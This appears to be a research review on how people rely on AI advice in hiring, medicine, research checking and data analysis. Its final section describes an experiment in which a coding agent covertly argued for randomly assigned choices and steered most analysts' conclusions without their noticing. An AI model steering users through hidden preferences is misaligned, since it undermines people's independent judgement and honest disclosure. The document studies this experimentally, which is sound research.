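Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) already used the phrase "fall asleep at the wheel" in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, which is about whether an organisation should leave the final decision to a worker or to an AI. The answer depends partly on whether the worker shares the organisation's goals. For example, a lorry driver might prefer a route through a friend's town, or a hiring manager might want to discriminate. It also depends on how much effort the worker puts into finding a good option, since workers have less reason to look for one if the AI is likely to find one anyway.

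In the model, a worker and an AI each look for a worthwhile project. The worker finds one with probability *e*, which rises with effort, and the AI finds one with probability *E*, which measures its quality. The AI always picks the project that is best for the employer. The worker picks a personal favourite, which gives the employer only a fraction *α* of the best project's value. If the AI's choice goes ahead, the worker gets only a fraction *β* of the personal benefit their own choice would bring. If both find a project, the one with the final say decides which goes ahead.

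The worker decides how hard to try before learning what the AI has found. When the worker has the final say, their benefit from finding a project is proportional to 1 − βE, because they could otherwise fall back on the AI's choice. When the AI has the final say, the benefit is proportional to 1 − E, because the worker's discovery matters only if the AI finds nothing. In both arrangements, the worker tries less hard as the AI improves, but they always try at least as hard when they have the final say as when the AI does.

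The next table applies these formulas to an invented case in which α = 0.8, β = 0.5 and effort costs e²/2. Payoffs are percentages of what the employer's best project is worth.

| AI quality *E* | Effort if the worker decides | Employer's payoff | Effort if the AI decides | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 80% | 1.00 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 73% | 0.75 | 70% |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 72.5% | 0.50 | 70% |
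| 0.75 | 0.63 | 78% | 0.25 | 80% |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 90% | 0.00 | 100% |

A mediocre AI leaves the employer worse off than no AI, whether the worker or the AI makes the decision. The employer does better to leave the decision to the worker while the AI is weak, because this preserves more effort, and to let the AI decide once it is strong. As in Dell'Acqua's model, the numbers overstate the worker's ability, since they assume the worker would always find a project without the AI.

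Athey and colleagues show that a better AI always pays if the worker's interests differ enough from the employer's, or if effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality. Otherwise, the employer may prefer to hold quality back. They distinguish four kinds of AI that an organisation might choose:

- *Replacement AI* is good enough to decide by itself, so the organisation makes it as accurate as possible.
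- *Augmentation AI* advises a worker who decides and whose effort barely responds to it, so better is still better.
- *Unreliable AI* has the final say but is deliberately less capable than it could be, so that the worker keeps looking.
- *Antagonistic AI* advises a worker who decides, and is biased towards options the worker dislikes. The worker then tries harder in order to avoid falling back on its suggestion.

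Antagonistic AI works only if the worker has the final say. When the AI decides, the worker's effort matters only in cases where the AI finds nothing, so biasing the AI's choices doesn't change how hard the worker tries.

Unlike the recruiters, workers here choose their effort before the AI reports, so they can't direct it to doubtful cases. That fits jobs such as supervising a self-driving lorry better than jobs in which each recommendation arrives with the case. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky did find effort crowd-out in practice, among people checking facts. But advice can also mislead people who haven't reduced their effort.

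### Double-counting

Suppose a doctor thinks that an X-ray favours disease by three to one, but the patient's history favours no disease by five to one. Together, they favour no disease by five to three. An AI that has read only the X-ray then reports odds of three to one in favour of disease. This tells the doctor nothing new. But a doctor who treats the AI's report as independent evidence will count the X-ray twice and wrongly conclude that the evidence favours disease by nine to five.

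Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. It is tempting because agreement between independent sources is strong evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand, where a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. A flag from one of them raises the patient's chance of disease to only 6.5%. If both flag the patient based on independent evidence, the chance is 83.1%. But if both flags came from the same feature of the same scan, the chance is still 6.5%.

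Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when double-counting makes AI advice harmful. The same six researchers wrote both papers. They model evidence as a pool of cues, and the person and the AI each see some of them. *Overlap* is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. *Capability* measures how informative someone's cues are in total, and determines how often they would be right on their own. *Trust* is the weight the person gives the AI's evidence relative to the weight it deserves, so a trust of 1 means no discount.

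An ideal reasoner who knows the overlap adjusts for it, and then AI advice never does harm. A person who ignores overlap simply adds the two bodies of evidence together:

total evidence = own evidence + trust × AI's evidence

The person then chooses whichever answer the total favours. This leads to one of three outcomes, which Kong and colleagues call regions, depending on the AI's capability. In the *complementarity* region, the person and the AI do better together than either would alone. In the *impairment* region, the person would do better without the AI. In the *automation* region, the AI would do better without the person, because the person's double-counting and misplaced weights only add noise.

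Impairment is possible only when overlap exceeds 1 − trust/2. With full trust, this requires the person to already have more than half of the AI's evidence. The table applies the paper's formulas to an invented person who is right 75% of the time alone and ignores overlap completely. Each range is for the AI's accuracy on its own.

| Overlap | Trust | Person does best alone | Best together | AI does best alone |
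|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | Never | Up to 80% | Above 80% |
| 50% | 0.285 | Never | Up to 78% | Above 78% |
| 90% | 1 | Below 73% | 73% to 76% | Above 76% |
| 90% | 0.285 | Below 64% | 64% to 75% | Above 75% |

When the AI and the person know mostly the same things, working together helps over a narrower range of AI accuracy, with a higher minimum and a lower maximum. Lower trust protects people from a weak AI that mostly repeats what they know, because they give the repetition less weight. But it also leads them to use less of a strong AI's advice, so the AI alone starts to outperform the team at a lower level of accuracy. Kong and colleagues therefore argue against always trying to raise trust to 1. They also suggest training AI to supply what people miss, which would improve joint decisions even if the AI itself became no more accurate.

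A more capable AI can lead to worse decisions because it gives the person more evidence to count twice. With 90% overlap and full trust, the invented person's accuracy starts at 75%, falls by less than one point to 74.1% as the AI's accuracy rises from 50% to 64%, and then recovers. Under the paper's formula, improving the AI lowers the person's accuracy only while the AI's capability is less than half the person's, whatever the overlap and trust. For someone who is right 75% of the time, that means an AI that is right less than about 68% of the time.

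Double-counting can't explain why recruiters might judge better with an AI that is 75% accurate than with one that is 85% accurate. Both AIs were more accurate than unaided recruiters, and in that range, a more accurate AI leads to better decisions under the model.

### Overlap and trust among ChatBench users

Kong and colleagues then estimated overlap and trust from ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. The experimenters randomly assigned each worker to one of two 2024 chatbots, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The analysis covers 2,199 answers by 315 workers who first answered alone, talked to a chatbot that recommended a definite answer, and then answered again.

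The advice helped a great deal. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% across the two chatbots, but neither produced clear complementarity:

| | Person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 79.5% | 78.7% |

GPT-4o falls in the automation region. Llama-3.1-8b lies on the border between complementarity and automation, because the difference between 79.5% and 78.7% could easily be due to chance.

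Workers gave the chatbots' evidence only about 28.5% of the weight it deserved. At that level of trust, impairment would require overlap above 86%. The preferred estimates of overlap are 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama-3.1-8b. An alternative method gives 48% and 37%, which reverses the order of the two chatbots, but both figures are still far below 86%. Overlap also varied by subject, from about 20% in maths to 4% in physics and roughly zero in moral reasoning.

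These overlap figures are rough. The preferred method uses how often people in general got each question right without help, because the cues an individual worker had can't be identified from the data. The two methods also give different results on whether workers allowed for overlap partly or completely, although neither result is consistent with workers ignoring it. The low estimate of trust is more reliable because both methods produce nearly the same figure.

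With GPT-4o, workers therefore lost more accuracy by relying on the chatbot too little than by relying on it too much. When the chatbot disagreed with a worker's first answer, the worker followed it 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule for choosing between the two answers based only on the worker's stated confidence and the chatbot's usual accuracy on that question. Under this rule, workers would have followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements, and accuracy would have risen from 85.1% to 87.7%.

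Applying the same rule to Llama-3.1-8b would have lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Kong and colleagues suggest that workers did better than the rule because they could read the chatbot's answer and judge its reasoning, while the rule was based only on how often the chatbot was right on similar questions.

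## How far can the recruiter result be trusted?

The recruiter experiment is good evidence that a more accurate AI barely improved people's decisions, but weak evidence that it made them worse. Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI made about one more correct decision per hundred than those with the 85% accurate AI, a difference for which Dell'Acqua gives a p-value of 0.52. That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true differences that fit the data) from four percentage points in favour of the 75% AI to two in favour of the 85% AI.

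So the experiment can't establish which AI led to more correct decisions, but it does suggest that recruiters wasted most of the better AI's advantage. The 85% AI was right about ten more times per hundred than the other AI, yet even at the end of the interval most favourable to it, its users made only two more correct decisions per hundred.

Compared with unaided recruiters, those using the 75% AI gained 3.1 points and those using the 85% AI gained 2.1 points. Only the first gain is statistically significant, but the two estimates are almost the same, so the difference in significance is not good evidence that the less accurate AI helped more.

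### The confidence scale

The claim that the weaker AI led to better judgements therefore depends on the 10-point scale, which combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The gap on that scale is 0.21 points, with a 95% interval from just below zero to about 0.43.

Dell'Acqua registered the hypotheses before contacting any recruiter, which counts in the result's favour. If those hypotheses included the direction of this gap, a one-sided test would be reasonable and would halve the p-value to about 0.03. But the study had two main measures of accuracy, and so two chances to find a difference, and only one came close to significance. Collins understood the registration to highlight the confidence measure, while Dell'Acqua says that it covered both. The registration was under embargo when each of them wrote, so readers couldn't check it.

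The scale is also flawed because it rewards people for sounding sure. A recruiter who is right 75% of the time averages 7.75 by always answering "extremely confident", but only 5.75 for the same decisions by always answering "not confident at all". Anyone who is right more than half the time can raise their average score by claiming more confidence, even if they have no idea which of their decisions are wrong.

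Changing a wrong decision to a right one adds at most nine points to the score for that application, so one extra correct decision per hundred can account for at most about 0.09 of the 0.21-point gap. The rest must come from confidence. Recruiters with the 75% AI may have been better at recognising when they were right, which would be an improvement in judgement. Or they may just have felt surer because they had spent longer on each application. Average confidence for right and for wrong decisions would help to separate these explanations, but the paper's tables don't include it.

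### Did following the AI do harm, and did anyone learn?

Dell'Acqua estimates that following the AI on one more application lowered that application's score by 1.08 points, with a standard error of 0.59. The 95% interval runs from a loss of more than two points to a gain of about 0.1. The estimate is calculated from the same 0.21-point gap, so it isn't separate evidence, and any doubt about the gap applies to the estimate too.

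The same method gives the opposite result when it compares all three AI groups with the unaided recruiters. In that comparison, following the AI raises the score by 0.60 points and the chance of a correct decision by about ten percentage points. Much of that gain comes from the perfect AI, whose advice would not be expected to do harm.

The abstract also says that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved. Adding each AI's estimated effect to the unaided average gives these rates of correct decisions for the two halves of the scored task:

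| | First 16 applications | Last 16 applications |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70.9% | 73.8% |
| 75% AI | 74.2% | 76.9% |
| 85% AI | 72.8% | 76.3% |

All three groups improved by about three points. The 85% group improved slightly more than the 75% group, but the difference is far too small to mean anything. On the 10-point scale, the 75% AI's advantage over no AI was 0.295 in the first half and 0.302 in the second. Dell'Acqua calls these changes minimal. So although the recruiters with the 75% AI got faster, there is no sign that they improved at using its advice any more than the 85% group did.

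### Would the AI have done better alone?

Collins's main objection is that the experiment compares the wrong things. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time, matching the group with perfect predictions and beating every other group. Collins writes that the recruiters "aren't asleep enough", meaning that they should defer to the AI more rather than be made more alert. (Collins mistakenly applies this remark to the group with the 75% AI; the 85% accuracy mentioned in the post is the other AI's.) Collins would take people off simple prediction tasks like this one altogether.

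Collins wasn't sure whether the AI would also score higher than the recruiters on the confidence scale, because the paper doesn't say whether the AI produced confidence ratings. But the comparison doesn't require them. Someone who accepted every recommendation from the 85% AI and answered "very confident" each time would have averaged 7.95, higher than any of the four groups.

Employers may have reasons to keep people involved in hiring that this task left out. A recruiter may be able to spot applicants who game the software, or may know something about the job that the AI doesn't. The recruiters in this task had little chance to do either, because they judged only mathematical ability from survey records. If a person is going to make the decision anyway, the employer needs to know which AI that person works best with, rather than how well the AI would do alone.

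One strong result also supports that reply. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent on average 11.5 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, and a difference that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 200 experiments. Even Collins, who doubts the accuracy result, is "more optimistic about time and effort". A few long pauses can raise an average, and the paper doesn't report medians, but the finding that recruiters took longer with the weaker AI is hard to dismiss.

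At the recruiters' average rate of $40.25 an hour, spending an extra 11.5 seconds on each of 100 applications costs about $13. If the one-point gap in accuracy is real, that buys one more correct decision. An employer might be happy to pay that, especially if closer reading also caught applicants who were gaming the system. But always accepting the 85% AI's recommendation would have produced about ten more correct decisions per hundred than either group made, without anyone reading the applications.

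### Accuracy or wording?

Collins also points out that the descriptions the two groups read of their AI differed in more than the percentages. Recruiters with the 85% AI read that the company was "very pleased" with the candidates it had selected, and that it had made "a few" mistakes on close calls. Recruiters with the 75% AI read "pleased" and "some" instead. Any of these phrases could have changed how recruiters behaved. Collins suspects that the percentages themselves had no effect, because people tend not to react differently to numbers in that range.

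Recruiters could also learn about their AI in the eight practice rounds that came with recommendations and feedback. Over those rounds, the 85% AI would make 1.2 mistakes on average and the 75% AI would make two. It would be hard to tell the two apart from so few rounds, so recruiters probably got much of their sense of the AI's accuracy from the instructions.

Dell'Acqua's experiment changed the AI and its description together, so the results don't show which of them mattered. If the wording kept recruiters attentive, an employer could buy the better AI and describe it more cautiously, and would have no reason to choose a worse one. Collins proposes an experiment that mixes the descriptions, so that some recruiters get the better AI with the more modest wording.

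### How much wrong advice did recruiters accept?

"Falling asleep" suggests that recruiters with the 85% AI accepted too many of its mistakes. The arithmetic behind the estimated overrides also shows how often they did so. It needs only three figures:

- *F* is the share of recommendations that recruiters followed.
- *A* is the share of their decisions that were correct.
- *a* is the share of recommendations that were right.

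Let *w* be the share of all applications on which recruiters followed wrong advice. They then followed right advice on F − w of them, and overrode wrong advice on 1 − a − w. With only two possible answers, these are the only ways to be correct, so A = (F − w) + (1 − a − w). Rearranging gives:

w = (F − A + 1 − a) ÷ 2

| | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed (*F*) | 53.1% | 73.9% | 84.9% |
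| Correct decisions (*A*) | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Followed wrong advice (*w*) | 1.4% | 7.3% | about 0% |
| Share of wrong recommendations accepted | 5% | 48% | – |
| Share of right recommendations accepted | 69% | 78% | 85% |

The last three rows are calculated from rounded averages that Dell'Acqua had already adjusted for the candidates and the recruiters' characteristics, so they are estimates rather than counts. The perfect-prediction column is a useful check because that AI gave no wrong advice to follow, and the formula gives almost exactly zero, as it should.

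The estimates for the 85% group are robust. Shifting both *F* and *A* by two standard errors, in whichever directions change the results most, still leaves these recruiters accepting between about 34% and 63% of wrong recommendations and close to 78% of right ones. They therefore both over-relied and under-relied on the AI.

Under-reliance reduced the recruiters' accuracy more than over-reliance did. About seven in ten of their overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. If they had caught all of the AI's mistakes but still rejected the same correct recommendations, they would have been right about 82% of the time, short of the AI's 85%. If they had instead accepted all the correct recommendations and the same share of the mistakes, they would have been right about 93% of the time. Inattention may explain some of the mistakes they accepted, but it can't easily explain why they so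 often made the effort to reject good advice.

The estimate for the 75% group is much harder to believe. If recruiters accepted only 5% of the wrong recommendations, they were right about 95% of the time on candidates the AI got wrong, but only 69% of the time on candidates it got right. Unaided recruiters were right only about 72% of the time overall, and the AI's mistakes were supposed to be on close calls, which ought to be hard for people too. It would be very odd if recruiters did so much better on the close calls than on the rest.

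The 53% follow rate is strange because even recruiters who never saw the AI's recommendations would be expected to agree with them more often than that. A recruiter who is right 75.4% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the AI's, would agree with the 75% accurate AI on about 63% of applications. They would agree even more often if they both found the same candidates difficult.

Small errors in the averages partly explain the low estimate. It rises from 5% to 13% if the AI was right on only 70% of the scored applications, and to about 17% if *F* and *A* are each off by two standard errors. Even these figures are surprisingly low. Perhaps the AI and the recruiters misjudged very different candidates, or perhaps the adjustments distort the averages too much for this calculation. A count of the right and wrong recommendations each group accepted would settle the question. Until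 someone publishes one, the 5% is not good evidence that a weaker AI makes people excellent at spotting its mistakes.

### Publication and replication

In December 2024, Collins expected the paper to appear in a good journal soon, but doubted that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The treatment was weak and the p-value barely reached the usual threshold, both of which are common in findings that later fail to replicate.

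No journal version or direct replication seems to have appeared since. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2026 article in *Organization Science* by Dell'Acqua, Mollick and others, still cites the recruiter study as a 2022 working paper. Another of Dell'Acqua's experiments, on automation in a Super Mario game, was also a working paper in 2022, and the article cites its journal version. A paper can stay unpublished for many reasons, so this is only weak evidence against the result, but the analysis may not have been through a journal's review.

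A convincing replication would need many more recruiters than the 81 in the main comparison, about 40 of whom used each AI. If the true gap in correct decisions is one percentage point, a replication would need roughly 1,500 recruiters across the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. About 180 would be enough to detect a gap of 0.21 on the 10-point scale, but that wouldn't show whether recruiters had judged better or only felt more confident.

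### Popular accounts

Many people know the experiment from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*. In an extract published as *Why great AI produces lazy humans*, Mollick (2024) writes that recruiters with the high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with "low-quality AI or no AI at all". The comparison with no AI is wrong, because recruiters with the 85% AI scored slightly higher on both measures, though neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

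Several of Mollick's other claims also go too far. The recruiters with the 85% AI did not follow it "blindly", since they overrode about a quarter of its recommendations. They did improve over time, by about as much as the other recruiters. Mollick also says they became less skilled in their own judgement, but Dell'Acqua tested recruiters without AI only at the start, so the experiment can't show whether anyone's skills declined. They may well have "missed out on some brilliant applicants", but the paper reports only whether decisions fell on the right side of a cutoff, not how good the rejected candidates were.

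The mistake about unaided recruiters matters because Mollick cites the study to explain why management consultants did worse with GPT-4 than without it on a problem chosen so that the AI would fail. In the recruiter study, all three groups with AI did at least as well as the group without it, so the results don't show that AI advice can be worse than no advice.

The HBS AI Institute correctly reports the direction of the difference between the two AIs, but it calls the results "clear and striking", which is true of the time recruiters spent and not of their accuracy. It also says that recruiters with the 75% AI learned its weaknesses and improved to compensate. The paper's abstract contains much the same claim, but the half-by-half results don't support it.

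## How often do people follow wrong or biased AI advice at work?

In simulated work tasks, people often follow wrong or biased AI advice, and job experience protects them only partly, if at all. No single rate applies to every job, because experimenters choose how often the AI errs and what counts as a bad decision varies. For example, a nurse might misjudge how ill a patient is, while a hiring manager might make a series of choices that each look reasonable but together shut out one racial group.

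Most of these experiments compare good advice with bad, or advice with none, so they show how much people follow an AI. The experiment that gave recruiters AIs of different accuracy instead tested which AI people work best with.

### Racially biased hiring recommendations

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. That review protects applicants only if the reviewers correct the AI's biases, and Wilson and colleagues tested whether they would in an experiment.

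The results come from 528 adults in the United States who signed up through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They were not known to be professional recruiters. When asked how much experience they had hiring or managing staff, 39% said they had a little, which was the most common answer.

For each of four vacancies, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs, and then chose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. Names and memberships of student or cultural associations signalled the candidates' race, and all the names were men's. Wilson and colleagues used ratings from another 40 people to pick four work histories of similar quality for each job. The fifth candidate's work history belonged to a different occupation, so anyone who chose him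 probably wasn't paying attention.

Wilson and colleagues excluded the vacancies for which a participant chose the fifth candidate. In the rest, the participant had picked either two white candidates and one non-white candidate, or one white and two non-white. Someone with no racial preference would pick a white majority about half the time.

Participants filled the first vacancy without AI. For the other three, they saw simulated recommendations with different degrees of bias:

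- *Neutral*: the AI recommended one white candidate and one other.
- *Moderate*: the AI favoured white candidates about as strongly as three real language models did when Wilson and colleagues had them rank CVs. Some participants saw the mirror image, with the same degree of bias against white candidates.
- *Severe*: the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

The table shows how often the AI favoured white candidates and how often participants chose a white majority. The well-paid jobs had average salaries of $110,000 to $135,000, and the low-paid ones $30,000 to $35,000.

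| | AI, well-paid jobs | People, well-paid jobs | AI, low-paid jobs | People, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate, for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate, against white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe, for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe, against white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

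Participants reproduced moderate bias almost exactly. They resisted severe bias a little, but their choices were still much closer to the AI's than to the ones they made alone. A few of the smaller shifts, such as the fall from 41% to 23% for low-paid jobs, could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is clear.

The candidates were equally well qualified, so following the AI did not mean hiring a worse one. Using its recommendation to break a tie was not unreasonable, and no single choice counts as over-reliance. The harm appears only across many decisions, when one group is repeatedly passed over. People are also easy to sway when candidates are tied, and the experiment can't show whether participants would have followed a biased AI if it had recommended a clearly weaker candidate.

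Some participants were also careless, choosing the unqualified candidate for 345 of the 2,300 vacancies (15%). Wilson and colleagues dropped those vacancies, and another 429 because of an error in how often early participants saw each kind of recommendation, which left 1,526.

People with a low opinion of the AI were still sometimes swayed by its bias. Participants who rated its recommendations as poor were still about 45% less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when a severely biased AI recommended only candidates of other races. Among those who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, severe bias changed choices by only 4% on average when it matched the stereotype of white people in well-paid jobs and others in low-paid ones, but by 49% when it ran the other way. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice and discount a familiar stereotype more easily.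 This part of the analysis was exploratory, and participants gave their opinions of the AI only after making their choices.

The experiment also tested whether taking an implicit association test before choosing candidates affected people's choices. The test is a sorting task that uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, in this case between race and social status. Some employers already use such tests in bias training. Participants who took the test first were about 13% more likely to pick candidates who went against the stereotype. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect overall, but no individual comparison was significant, and people's test scores did not predict their choices.

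### What recruiters say about using AI

A recruiter's AI may also influence a hiring decision without recommending anyone. If a chatbot drafts a job description and adds a degree requirement that the job doesn't need, the recruiter may reject good applicants who lack the degree. The two-by-two table of accepted and overridden recommendations doesn't capture this influence.

Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 people in the United States who had used generative AI in hiring. Most were recruiters or heads of recruitment, and 14 discussed using ChatGPT. Those who gave a figure had between one and 27 years of experience. The interviews took place between September and December 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Interviewers asked people to reconstruct their most recent hire, because a specific event is easier to recall accurately than a general habit.

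The recruiters said they had the final say, and that AI either made no decisions or did only low-level tasks. Surati and colleagues argue that this picture is incomplete, because the recruiters also described using AI to define what a job required, write the criteria for judging interviews, and summarise what candidates had said. Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" because it shapes the information recruiters later use to decide.

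Many of the recruiters also felt they had little choice about using AI. Some had managers who insisted on it, and others needed to keep up with applicants who used it themselves. Applicants' use of AI had made written applications harder to trust, which pushed some recruiters towards judging people by "vibe checks". The recruiters reported only marginal gains in efficiency, and Surati and colleagues saw signs that recruiters, especially junior ones, were losing skills.

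Interviews like these are good evidence of which parts of the work involve AI and how recruiters think about it, which an experiment with ready-made recommendations can't show. They don't show how often an AI-written summary was misleading or whether anyone hired the wrong person because of it. The recruiters were speaking from memory, and three withheld details because of company policy. The recruiters also believe they are in control, while Surati and colleagues doubt it, and the interviews can't settle this without evidence of what the recruiters would have decided if the AI had framed the information differently.

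### Nurses and doctors

Past medical cases have known outcomes, so researchers can tell when advice about them was wrong. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), a commentary by the researchers who ran the study, describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten real intensive care cases. They rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Accurate ratings would be high for patients who went on to need emergency attention and low for the rest.

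Participants worked with no AI, with an AI's percentage estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, with AI notes highlighting relevant vital signs, or with both. When the estimates were most accurate, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the estimates were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse.

The percentages describe how well people separated emergencies from other cases, so a decline can exceed 100%. Suppose that nurses without AI give emergencies an average concern rating of 7 and other patients a 4, a gap of three points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% decline would close it, and a 120% decline would reverse it, so that the nurses worried more about the patients who were safe. The worst predictions therefore left participants almost unable to tell the two kinds of patient apart, or led them to rate safe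 patients as more concerning than emergencies.

These figures describe the extremes, not the average case. If every prediction were either as good as the best or as bad as the worst, the AI would help on average as long as fewer than roughly a third of its predictions were misleading. But in an average, small improvements for many patients can offset a disaster for one, which is why AI Frontiers argues that hospitals should test good, mediocre and poor predictions separately.

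The algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses without AI found easy, so nurses with AI could in principle have corrected it, but they misjudged those cases too. Adding the notes to the percentage made no significant difference, and the notes alone had a similar but weaker effect. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants hadn't reduced their effort or deliberately left the decision to the AI, so paying them to try harder might not have helped.

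AI advice can mislead doctors whether it is written out or given as a percentage. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Two groups worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, but for one group the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. That group scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

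Those scores cover all six cases, only three of which contained planted errors. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three, the drop on the cases with errors was about twice the overall drop. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that doctors did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not that they would have done better with no advice.

### Checking published research

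AI can also make people worse at finding mistakes that the AI doesn't mention. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues tested this in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) with 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, at seven events in 2024. They randomly divided the researchers into 103 teams, most with three members, and gave each team seven hours to check a published study in economics, political science or psychology. Each team received the article, the data and the original code, and had to reproduce a few key results, look for errors in the code or data, and propose up to two further tests of whether the findings held up.

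Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT however they liked. A third group of teams had to leave the work to ChatGPT and were not supposed to read the article, the code or the data themselves.

| | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found, average | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found, average | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

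Teams with ChatGPT's help found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it, and a difference that large would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.006). A major error was one that could affect the study's conclusions, such as a mistake in how the original researchers had constructed a key variable. The assisted teams found slightly more minor errors, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups did about equally well on the other tasks.

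Brodeur and colleagues counted the errors that teams found, not the advice they accepted, so this result does not measure over-reliance. It is closer to the omission errors in Skitka's flight simulations, where students missed problems that their monitoring aid had not flagged. The cause is less clear here, because the assisted teams may have assumed there were no errors where ChatGPT flagged none, or they may have spent time on prompts that they would otherwise have spent reading code.

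Among the assisted teams, those that sent ChatGPT fewer prompts tended to find fewer errors, which doesn't suggest that heavier use was the problem. However, the difference was not statistically significant, and the teams chose how much to use it. In later group discussions, assisted participants said they had given ChatGPT routine jobs, such as finding files and writing standard code, and kept control of the ideas. They also said it had sped up the work, but they reproduced the results no faster than the unaided teams.

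The researchers had no money at stake, and everyone became a co-author of the paper regardless of how well their team did. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the comparison may give different results with current models.

### Analysts who followed a coin flip

Much professional work involves choices with no single right answer. A company measuring whether a training scheme works must decide what to count as success, whom to compare, and how to weight the results. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts still make these choices themselves when an AI agent does the coding and calculation.

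Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, tested that assumption with 50 professional analysts who had experience in estimating cause and effect from data. Each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on data about a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of its members had signed up for an advice programme, and the board wanted to know whether to expand it or close it. The analysts had to make four decisions along the way, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with the two options for each:

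- *Outcome*: crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs.
- *Method*: compare how farms changed over time, or compare their levels and adjust for other differences.
- *Farms covered*: those that had enrolled, or the whole membership.
- *Weighting*: count every farm equally, or give more weight to those that produce more.

Both options were defensible in each decision. A coin flip for each analyst and decision determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent received a hidden instruction to argue for it. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent was also instructed to stay honest, not falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its position. The analysts knew they were working with an AI but not that it had a randomly chosen preference.

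The analysts went with the agent's side 86% of the time. A coin flip chose that side, so they would have agreed with it only about 50% of the time if the agent had no influence. An 86% rate would result if the agent settled 72% of the decisions and the other 28% went its way half the time by chance.

The headline of *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), says AI controlled 86% of key decisions, but that figure includes decisions that matched the AI's by chance. The article also gives a more telling figure: 60% of analysts switched when they had already taken a side and the agent disagreed.

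The four decisions mattered because each could move the programme's estimated benefit by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that they could correctly predict 82% of the analysts' recommendations to expand or close the programme from the agent's four assigned preferences alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The agent also had an assigned preference about the recommendation itself, but this made a difference of 17 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). The agent seems to have influenced the conclusion mainly through the earlier choices. Surati and colleagues suspect that something similar happens when AI writes the criteria that recruiters use.

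The experiment measures deference, and it doesn't show that the analysts made mistakes or over-relied on the agent, since neither option was wrong. An analyst with no strong view about weighting loses nothing by taking a well-argued suggestion, and one who switches sides may have heard a good reason to. Herdağdelen and colleagues can't say whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along, and a human coworker who argued just as well might have had a similar effect.

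Deference can still do harm when many people use the same agent. If the agent always recommends the same defensible method, a hundred analysts who follow it will reach similar conclusions, and readers may mistake this for a hundred independent confirmations. An agent's ordinary preferences would push all the analysts the same way, unlike the coin flips in the experiment, which pushed them in different directions.

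The analysts' own accounts would not have helped a reader notice the agent's influence. Most analysts accurately recalled their decisions, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on an AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. However, the analysts were asked to justify their choices, and someone who finds an argument convincing may not think to say where it came from.

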